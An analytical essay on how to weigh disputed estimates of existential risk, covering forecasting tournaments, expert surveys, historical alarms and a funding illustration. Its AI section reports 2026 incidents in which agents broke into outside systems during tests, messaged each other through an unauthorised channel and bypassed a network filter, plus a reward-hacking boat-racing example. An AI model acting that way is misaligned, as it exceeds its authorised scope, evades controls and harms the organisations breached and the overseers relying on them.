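### Four months of argument

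The institute had expected discussing the evidence to bring participants' views closer together, but it hardly did. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating on clues about the future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will prove them wrong soon. The researchers also point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

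The pattern in the forecasts has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks the danger will come from systems far more capable than today's should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the next eighty.

The mistakes about other people's views are harder to excuse, but they don't tell us much about the risk either. Participants who best predicted the others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. But someone who assumes that others think as she does will predict their answers well if her own view is common. Most people in the tournament gave fairly low estimates, so a sceptic could have predicted well without understanding how the others thought.

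Different priors could also have kept the two sides from agreeing. The same argument should move someone who starts near 50% by many more percentage points than someone who starts at 1%, so both sides could have updated correctly and ended up further apart.

The discussions also weren't very good. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant remembered spending 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. Most teammates appeared only as anonymous usernames. Another participant said they had never changed their mind about anything complicated in a comment thread.

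### What sceptics and worried experts disagree about

The institute therefore tried again with fewer people and more conversation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 with 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts. They had eight weeks to read, talk on video calls and look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

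| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

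Even the drop from 25% to 20% wasn't entirely due to persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. They agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed humans at everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

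The two groups' agreement about the next thousand years covered more than extinction. The question also counted a 50% fall in population caused by misaligned AI, and a collapse in human well-being. Still, the agreement shows that the sceptics' 0.12% doesn't mean they thought AI was safe. Many of them thought it could go very badly, but later and less completely than the concerned group feared, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A funder who believes the sceptics has more time, though, so spending money now is less urgent.

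Few events before 2030 would settle the dispute. One of the questions that would do most to narrow it was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. They illustrate what they consider a fairly informative question with a sceptic whose estimate starts at 1%. The question has a 20% chance of a worrying answer, which would raise the estimate to 3.4%, while a reassuring answer would lower it to 0.4%. The sceptic would stay far below the concerned group in either case.

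The sceptics mostly wanted demonstrations and doubted that long theoretical arguments are much use for forecasting. They expected the world to keep changing slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group gave more weight to theory and started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The two groups chose different reference classes, and neither could show the other why its own was right.

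Each group also said it would learn a lot if its own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would assume their peers had found surprising new evidence. That deference is reasonable, but each side was mainly deferring to people who already agreed with it, so a funder who hears the same view from eleven such people has heard far fewer than eleven independent opinions.

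### Whether accuracy so far shows whom to believe

If the experts or the superforecasters had clearly made better short-term predictions, a funder might trust that group's long-term estimates more. In 2022, before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

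In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first check of the tournament's forecasts, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covered 38 questions whose answers were known by the middle of that year. Superforecasters and experts did almost equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public.

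But accuracy had no meaningful relation to how large people thought the long-term risks were. Among the experts, those who were worried about AI and those who weren't had made very similar near-term predictions. Finding out who was right about 2024 therefore couldn't favour either side. (More accurate members of the public did tend to give lower estimates of extinction, but this pattern didn't hold for the experts.)

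The groups did differ on AI progress, which both underestimated. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
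| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Suppose these were four independent tests of the two groups' views about AI. The results would then favour the experts by

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65$$

to one. They weren't independent, because language models improved quickly and that raised all four results together. If we treat them as a single test of average strength, they favour the experts by about three to one.

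This changes the estimated risk only modestly. If a funder thinks each group is equally likely to have the right estimate of extinction risk from AI, she should put the risk at 1.7%. If she trusts the experts three times as much as the other group, the risk rises to 2.3%, and it can't go above 3% however much she trusts them. She shouldn't move that far unless she thinks accuracy about exam scores is a sign of accuracy about extinction, and nothing in the tournament's results so far supports that.

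The experts' advantage on AI may also reflect a habit of expecting fast change, which would help explain why they did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Both groups were too optimistic there, but the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

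Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen builds up an excellent record on such questions, but would also fail to predict an extinction.

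Some people use track records to argue for higher estimates. A reader of the tournament announcement noticed that several of the strongest performers in Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, including the forecasting team Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader, who also had a high estimate, admitted that this might be why they noticed the pattern, that it rested on a handful of cases, and that people in the same community influence one another.

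More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, and some may show more clearly which group forecasts better. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one, because both groups expected him not to.

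### Do people worry less because they know less?

One explanation for the disagreement is that many AI researchers have never studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience in machine learning how well they knew various concepts. Of the respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and it is a central step in the case for worrying. The people least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned.

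Field found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that we can turn off if it goes wrong, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives for control and self-preservation. Some respondents took catastrophic risks seriously but also thought they were overstated. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, and 43% thought people generally overstate them.

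Field suggests that researchers should start by explaining the basic concepts better. If people are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, a funder can mostly ignore their dissent and should expect some of them to become worried as they learn.

Concern could just as well lead to familiarity, because people who find the danger plausible go on to read about it and learn the vocabulary, while people who find it far-fetched spend their time on something else. Theologians know more about theology than atheists do, on average, but hardly anyone takes that as strong evidence that God exists. The safety researchers in Field's survey were also less familiar with harder ideas from ordinary machine learning, such as Markov random fields. A sceptic could use this to argue that people worry about AI because they don't know enough engineering, but that argument would have the same weakness.

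The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. They knew the concepts and were much more worried than everyone else, so they could account for part of the correlation. Finding out whether knowledge matters among ordinary researchers would require analyzing their answers without those of the safety researchers.

The 2023 project gives some evidence on whether ignorance causes scepticism. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and learned to state the other side's case well, but their median estimate only went from 0.10% to 0.12%, so ignorance doesn't explain these sceptics' views. However, the organisers had picked them because they disagreed strongly with the concerned group. An engineer who has never thought about the question might be much easier to persuade, and a funder should probably give that engineer's dismissal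 less weight than that of someone who has studied the question for 80 hours.

### Who answers the surveys

Self-selection affects the worried side too. About 42% of the experts in the XPT had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That community has long taken risks from AI seriously, so the gap between the two groups may partly reflect who was recruited rather than what expertise teaches. One reader suggested that personality mattered as well, though nobody has tested this. On this view, superforecasters are used to months-long tournaments, but an expert has to be unusually open to odd ideas to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers, and so may also be more open to arguments that extinction is likely.

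Low response rates create a similar problem. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 of them, about a tenth, responded. Of those, 77%, or about 85 people, thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8%, if all the people who didn't respond disagreed, to 98%, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but people with no interest in the subject are probably less likely to fill in a survey about it.

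Selection is strongest among people who work on existential risk full time. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in this field asked attendees for the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%. The lowest answer was 5%, which is higher than the median AI expert's estimate in the XPT. (The question was broader, because it included losing power. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%.)

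One attendee objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, recommended memos by central members of the group, and then polled everyone. An organiser replied that many attendees had thought about the questions long before and that some probably answered before reading the memos. Both may be right. These people have studied the subject more than almost anyone, but hardly anyone who concluded that the risk was tiny would have made a career of studying it or attended. A funder can learn a lot from their reasons, but much less from their median answer.

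### What faster progress would change

The summit's organisers also asked attendees when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median attendee gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. In a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023, the middle half of the answers to a similar question ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The earlier survey asked about full automation, but its respondents were also much less likely to have chosen their careers because they expected AGI soon.

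Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in expected timing account for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

A sceptic who underestimated how fast AI would progress has some reason to raise her estimate of the danger this century, because her optimism rested partly on having more time. How far she should raise it depends on why she was sceptical. In 2023, the sceptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all valuable cognitive work by 2100, yet they didn't expect it to displace humans as the main force in the world until 2450. A sceptic who now expects such AI decades earlier, but still thinks humans will stay in charge for centuries afterwards, disagrees with the worried experts mostly about what happens after such AI arrives, which better benchmark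 scores won't settle.

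## What became of earlier risks that were called speculative

Enough time has passed to see how several speculative risks of the last century turned out. These cases show how earlier disputes ended and what it cost to act before they were settled, but nobody can infer from them whether AI will destroy humanity.

### Ignition of the atmosphere

In 1942 a group of about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release more heat, which could fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later led the bomb project's theoretical division, describes what happened next. Robert Oppenheimer went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did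 a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him, and Emil Konopinski later did a much fuller calculation.

In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. A nuclear reaction would spread through the air only if each newly heated region produced more energy than it lost. Hot electrons radiate energy, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. They compared the gains with the losses, and where they lacked data they chose the assumption that made ignition most likely. For instance, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a reaction nearly every time two nuclei touched. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperatures. Heating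 enough air to those temperatures would have required a bomb far larger than any then under consideration, and in such a large volume another effect would have increased the losses.

They ended less confidently than they began, because they couldn't exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the same year Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who admitted knowing little nuclear physics, worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He thought an outsider would find the case for running even a slight risk of this very weak. In 1979, two physicists at Livermore finally showed that neither the air nor the oceans could burn this way under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as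 they contain.

Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had set a limit on the risk he would accept, though Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood him. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives it as three in a million, and points out that it's hard to see how any calculation could have produced either number. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Horgan's figure means about 800 expected deaths and the other about 7,000.

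These physicists got other things badly wrong, which raises doubts about whether anyone should have trusted them. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that the chemist George Kistiakowsky stood on an earthen mound five miles from the first test because he expected a yield of about 1 kiloton. The actual yield was 18.6 kilotons. Nine years later, the designers of the Castle Bravo test overlooked lithium-7's contribution to the yield, and the test spread fallout over part of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat. One fisherman died, as Ord and colleagues recount.

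The Bravo designers were trying to predict the most likely yield, so a reaction they had left out could easily make the real yield larger. The ignition calculation estimated the most energy the air could possibly release, so most errors in its inputs would have led it to overstate the danger. A missing reaction could still have invalidated the calculation, and the 1946 report conceded roughly this. Going ahead seems defensible given what the physicists knew, and checking took only some of their time, but it's harder to defend a small group secretly accepting the risk for everyone else.

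Physicists had recently made the opposite mistake about another nuclear danger. *Don't Worry*, a blog essay, discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to fear an explosive chain reaction in uranium. French experimenters had found that the reaction died out in their apparatus, and most scientists thought this was very likely true in general. The bomb worked five years later, after engineers had deliberately changed the conditions, using moderators to slow neutrons in reactors and materials, such as plutonium, that fast neutrons could split. The essay argues that a reassuring experiment is a good guide only if nobody can change the conditions or the result extrapolates smoothly to other conditions. Unlike the French experiment, which tested one arrangement of uranium and water, the ignition calculation covered every temperature a bomb might produce.

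### Famine from overpopulation

Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. In the 1971 revised edition, he extended this prediction to the 1980s. He also expected at least ten million people, most of them children, to starve each year of the 1970s.

Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, could point to rapid population growth and a recent food crisis. The world's population had taken about 80 years to double from one billion to two, and was now on course to double in 35. India had suffered famines in 1966 and 1967, which Macmillan's *Intensified Agriculture and the Green Revolution* describes as a close brush with mass starvation. Older scientists had given similar warnings, and Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about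 human harms* judges that his seemed at least plausible at the time. But his argument also depended on how much food farmers would be able to grow, and he was wrong about that.

India's wheat harvest rose by 45% in 1968, the year the book came out, to 16.5 million tonnes. It reached 32 million tonnes in 1980, according to The Wire. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* cites a widely accepted count by the economist Stephen Devereux of four to five million famine deaths in the 1970s, most of them caused by war. Ehrlich's minimum implied 100 million, at least twenty times as many. That count leaves out children who were weakened by hunger and died of disease. The world's overall death rate includes them, though, and instead of rising, as he had predicted, it fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023. (The death rates come from a hostile obituary,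 Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026).)

Ehrlich later complained that people quoted his scenarios as predictions. The book does call the scenarios possibilities, but the prologue contains no such hedge. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), he and his wife Anne, who co-wrote the original book, maintained that its basic message was even more important than it had been forty years earlier. Population growth may cause a catastrophe one day, but that is a different claim from the one about the 1970s and much harder to refute.

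The economist Julian Simon won a bet with Ehrlich about whether five metals would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990. Their real prices fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent him a check for $576.07. The bet gets more attention than it deserves, since metal prices swing a lot over ten years and don't measure the food supply. The harvests and death rates are much better evidence.

The alarm about population growth did great harm, though Ehrlich was not solely responsible, since other writers and international organisations also promoted population control. Many Indian states required sterilisation for access to water, electricity, ration cards or medical care. A 1977 NBC broadcast included in Retro Report put the number of sterilisations at more than 8 million, many of them forced. According to *Smithsonian*, China's one-child policy led to possibly 100 million coerced abortions.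 Ehrlich supported sterilisation campaigns and wrote that America should resort to compulsion if voluntary methods failed, but he didn't advocate the brutality of these programmes.

Concern about the food supply was sensible in 1968, and breeding better wheat was worth the money whether or not Ehrlich was right. Forced sterilisation would have been wrong even if his forecast had been right, because preventing births in the mid-1970s could do very little about famines he expected that same decade.

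### Ozone depletion

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

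$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}, \qquad \mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}.$$

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, where it would cause skin cancer and damage crops.

In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the basic theory that CFCs destroy ozone, although nobody had yet observed any loss caused by them. James Lovelock had already measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, and chemists could study the reactions in a laboratory. Manufacturers called for more evidence, and DuPont promised to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful.

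The size of the danger was much less certain than the mechanism. In 1976 the Academy estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. Its estimate rose to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and between 2% and 4% in 1984. Anyone following the research would reasonably have worried less in 1984 than in 1979.

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had dropped by more than a third. No model had predicted this. The models had left out reactions on cloud particles in the very cold polar air. These reactions turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly. Aircraft measurements in 1987 found high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low, which convinced most of the remaining doubters.

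The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the Antarctic ozone hole. Manufacturers could use other propellants or pumps, so the ban was fairly cheap. It did not cover refrigeration and many other uses, and world production later grew again. Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve their use of CFCs, and later strengthened this to a phase-out. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level around 2066.

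Molina and Rowland were right about how CFCs destroy ozone, but nobody had foreseen where the worst damage would appear or how soon. The early ban on the least important uses of CFCs looks sensible even without hindsight, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and those uses had good substitutes. The case shows how a speculative argument about the environment can succeed, but it doesn't show how an argument about extinction can, since hardly anyone claimed that ozone loss would end humanity.

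### Asteroid impact

Scientists began to take large impacts much more seriously in 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had found unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in a layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out. Other researchers attributed the extinction to volcanoes or gradual change. In 1991, researchers identified a buried crater in Mexico, which strengthened the case for an impact. Three years later, people watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter.

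In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre within ten years. It announced in 2011 that astronomers had passed 90%, and none of the objects they had found was on course to hit the Earth in the following century. The whole programme's budget in 2009 was only $4 million, according to the agency's inspector general.

The surveys cost little relative to how much they lowered the estimated risk. With one impact about every 600,000 years, the chance in any century is about 1 in 6,000. Once astronomers have found 90% of the objects and know that none of those will hit, the remaining chance is about 1 in 60,000. If one of the objects had been on a collision course, a survey would probably have given decades of warning. In 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, which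 shortened the moon's orbit by about half an hour.

Given what people knew in 1998, this was a good use of money. They disagreed about how much to spend on a rare danger, but they agreed on what to look for and how.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating *mirror bacteria*. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems, digestive enzymes and the viruses that attack bacteria all recognise molecules partly by shape, and many of these defences might therefore fail against it. The scientists feared such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies.

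Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought doing so was at least a decade away. They had evidence that enzymes struggle to digest mirror proteins and that these proteins often provoke a weaker immune response. They had much less evidence about whether a whole mirror bacterium would find enough food to thrive outside a laboratory.

They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, or fund attempts to, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They didn't ask for a ban on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Some of the signatories had been interested in making mirror cells. Scientists discussed the warning, and where to set the limits on research, at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

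The recommendation not to create mirror bacteria seems sensible because it gives up little. No industry depends on them, and researchers can pursue most of the medical benefits without them. Critics can reasonably worry that the restrictions will spread to harmless chemistry. If everyone follows the recommendation, nobody will ever test directly whether the bacteria would have been dangerous.

### Loss of control over AI

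In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel found the published case for an AI catastrophe surprisingly thin. It consisted mostly of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and essays by Yudkowsky. These typically imagined one system that suddenly became far more capable than any other, received a simple goal such as making paperclips, and took over the world to achieve it. Garfinkel thought that in real machine learning, researchers shape a system's behaviour while it is becoming capable, not afterwards. They had also trained systems to do things that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces. Few sceptical experts had written down where they thought the argument went wrong.

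He still favoured working on the problem, partly because he guessed that fewer than a hundred people worldwide were doing so with the long term in mind. When Ord published his estimates in 2020, the direct evidence came mainly from toy settings. In one well-known example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

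By late 2026 there was evidence from real networks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were the likely attackers, a week after the attack and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

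Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training and sent queries to an outside chatbot.

OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models after the September incident. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

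These incidents support two steps in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Capable systems can pursue a task by means their developers have forbidden, and they can gain access to computers and get around controls while doing so. Developers can also fail to notice this for days. In 2020, people had to argue for these claims mostly by analogy.

The later links remain untested. The agents in the July attack were already taking part in a hacking exercise, so the attack doesn't show that they had a lasting goal beyond it. A misconfigured test can also make it hard to tell a permitted target from a real one. No incident involved an AI system that kept control of resources despite a determined effort to shut it down, let alone one that could defeat every government or kill everyone. In the 2023 project, sceptics and worried experts said that one of the findings that would most narrow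 their disagreement was an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The 2026 incidents match only part of that description.

How much these incidents should change an estimate depends on which steps a person doubted. Someone who gave each of five steps a 60% chance started with an overall estimate of about 8%. If the incidents raise one step to 90%, the estimate rises to about 12%, and if they raise two, it rises to about 17%. Someone who already gave those steps 90%, and was sceptical because they thought AI would struggle to overpower humanity, should hardly change their estimate.

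Garfinkel suggested in 2018 that if a community stays equally worried about a risk while its reasons keep changing, its members should suspect themselves of motivated reasoning. The incidents fit the general claim that a trained system may pursue a goal in ways its makers didn't want. They shouldn't count as confirmation of the older story, in which a single system leaps ahead of all the others, because they don't fit it.

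The pauses are also evidence, though mostly about how people respond to warning signs. The sceptics had expected society to respond, and it did. But OpenAI's first pause didn't prevent another escape a few weeks later, and the companies themselves decided when each pause would end. Pausing was sensible whatever one thinks about extinction, because a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has enough reason to stop and find out why.

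### Why the cases give no base rate

Counting how many of these warnings came true doesn't give a reliable prior for the next one, because the result depends mainly on how many warnings someone chose to list. Under the formula for a coin of unknown bias, six cases without an extinction would give $(0+1)/(6+2)$, or 12.5%, while sixty would give 1.6%.

People also remember warnings because they proved right, as the chemists' warning about ozone did, or very wrong, as *The Population Bomb* did. They have forgotten hundreds of vaguer warnings and most of the confident dismissals. The 1940 *Scientific American* article attracts attention today mainly because of the atomic bombs of 1945.

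In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 environmental and health warnings that critics had called false alarms, and accepted only four. They counted a warning as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and later evidence gave high confidence that it wasn't real. One of the four was the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, where the government's response caused some deaths. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism didn't count, because no government had restricted the vaccine.

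Of the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed, about a third turned out to be real risks, about a third remained unresolved, and four (5%) were false alarms. They excluded the other roughly 26 for other reasons, such as a lack of regulation. Counting all 26 as false alarms too, and dropping the unresolved cases, would raise the share to about half. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the criteria in an earlier publication of the same study could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. And since the list started from alleged false alarms, even a perfect count couldn't show how often warnings in general are false.

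Preventing a disaster also removes evidence that the warning about it was right. Suppose that 20 of 100 warnings are about real dangers and people prevent 15 of the disasters. A historian who counts disasters would find five and wrongly conclude that the other 95 warnings were false. The warning about ozone could still be confirmed because scientists could measure the damage before governments stopped it and could measure the chemistry directly. Scientists may not get similar evidence about mirror bacteria if prevention succeeds.

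Only survivors can look back on extinction risks. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this problem in the collider argument, and better records can't solve it. Suppose humanity takes six gambles, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. It has a 53% chance of surviving them all, and the survivors will see six warnings and no extinction, just as they would if each gamble had carried a one-in-a-million risk.

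A fair sample would have to be chosen by warning, not by outcome. Researchers could collect every warning of a global catastrophe, including the forgotten ones, and every claim that a danger was negligible, from a fixed set of journals and government reports over several decades. Before looking up what happened, they would record each author's probability and date, what other experts thought, and what would count as the author being right. After checking the outcomes, they would have to estimate what would have happened without any response. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* describes a useful rule from a European study of early warnings, whose authors had to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" instead of by hindsight. Even then, the sample would be more informative about disasters that leave survivors than about extinction.

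### How the disputes ended, and what early action cost

| Case | How long the dispute lasted | What settled it | Main cost of acting early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Probably months among the physicists involved; a stronger proof took 37 years | Calculation | Some physicists' time |
| Famine in the 1970s | About ten years | Harvests and death rates | Forced sterilisations and abortions |
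| Ozone depletion | About 13 years | Measurements over Antarctica | Replacing the gas in spray cans |
| Large asteroids | About 13 years from NASA's goal to the result | Telescope surveys | A few million dollars a year |
| Mirror bacteria | Unresolved | – | Some abandoned research |
| Loss of control over AI | Unresolved | – | Weeks of interrupted training and a shelved model |

The physicists of 1942 could settle their dispute by calculation because they agreed on the physics. For ozone and asteroids, scientists had to take measurements. Experts on AI have no agreed theory from which to calculate the answer, and the most important measurement would be to build a far more capable system and observe what it does. They can still test intermediate claims, such as whether a system resists shutdown in a closed environment, much as chemists tested single reactions before anyone observed the ozone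 hole.

Ten or thirteen years is a long time to wait if a danger is growing. Waiting was harmful in the ozone dispute because CFCs released during it stayed in the air long after it ended. Waiting may also be harmful with AI if developers make their systems much more capable while the experts are still arguing.

How speculative a risk was had little to do with how burdensome early action was. Ignition was at least as speculative as famine, and investigating it took almost no resources. In the famine case, the terrible harm came from coercing people, while better wheat addressed the same fear and left people better fed. The burden also depended on how many people already relied on the technology. Biologists could give up mirror bacteria easily because none existed, and manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs in spray cans. Millions of people already use AI, so a long halt would be far more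 disruptive than the pauses of 2026, while more careful testing before release would be much less disruptive.

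## How the same budget is divided under each view

A funder has 100 units of money to divide between two risks of human extinction. (This is an illustration with made-up numbers.) Everyone agrees that risk A has a 1% chance of happening. Risk B is speculative. There is a 10% chance that it is real, in which case it has a 10% chance of happening, and otherwise there is no danger at all. B's overall probability is therefore

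$$0.1 \times 10\% + 0.9 \times 0\% = 1\%,$$

the same as A's.

Suppose the benefit of spending $s$ on a risk with probability $p$ is proportional to $p \times \ln(1+s)$. The logarithm means that each unit does less good than the one before, which is what we would expect if the best projects get money first. Once a risk has received 50 units, extra money does about a fiftieth as much good as it did at the start.

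If the next unit would do more good on one risk than on the other, the funder should move money towards it. So she has the best split when the next unit would do equally well on both. If she spends $a$ on A and $b$ on B, that means

$$\frac{p_A}{1+a} = \frac{p_B}{1+b}, \qquad a+b=100,$$

which gives

$$1+b = 102 \times \frac{p_B}{p_A+p_B}.$$

### Expected value and discounts

A funder who goes by expected value uses 1% for both risks. Then $1+b$ is 51, and she gives 50 to each. She treats the two numbers the same even though one is solid and the other is a guess. Someone who judges B by the arguments, and has already counted her doubts about them, would split the money this way. So would someone who averages the opinions of ten experts, if one says 10% and the other nine say there is no danger.

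A funder who distrusts untested estimates might shrink B's probability to 0.1%. Then

$$1+b = 102 \times \frac{0.1}{1.1} \approx 9.3,$$

so B gets about 8 and A gets about 92. Doubts about whether the money would help have the same effect as doubts about the danger. If B's probability stays at 1%, but money spent on B does only a fifth as much good as money spent on A, B gets 16.

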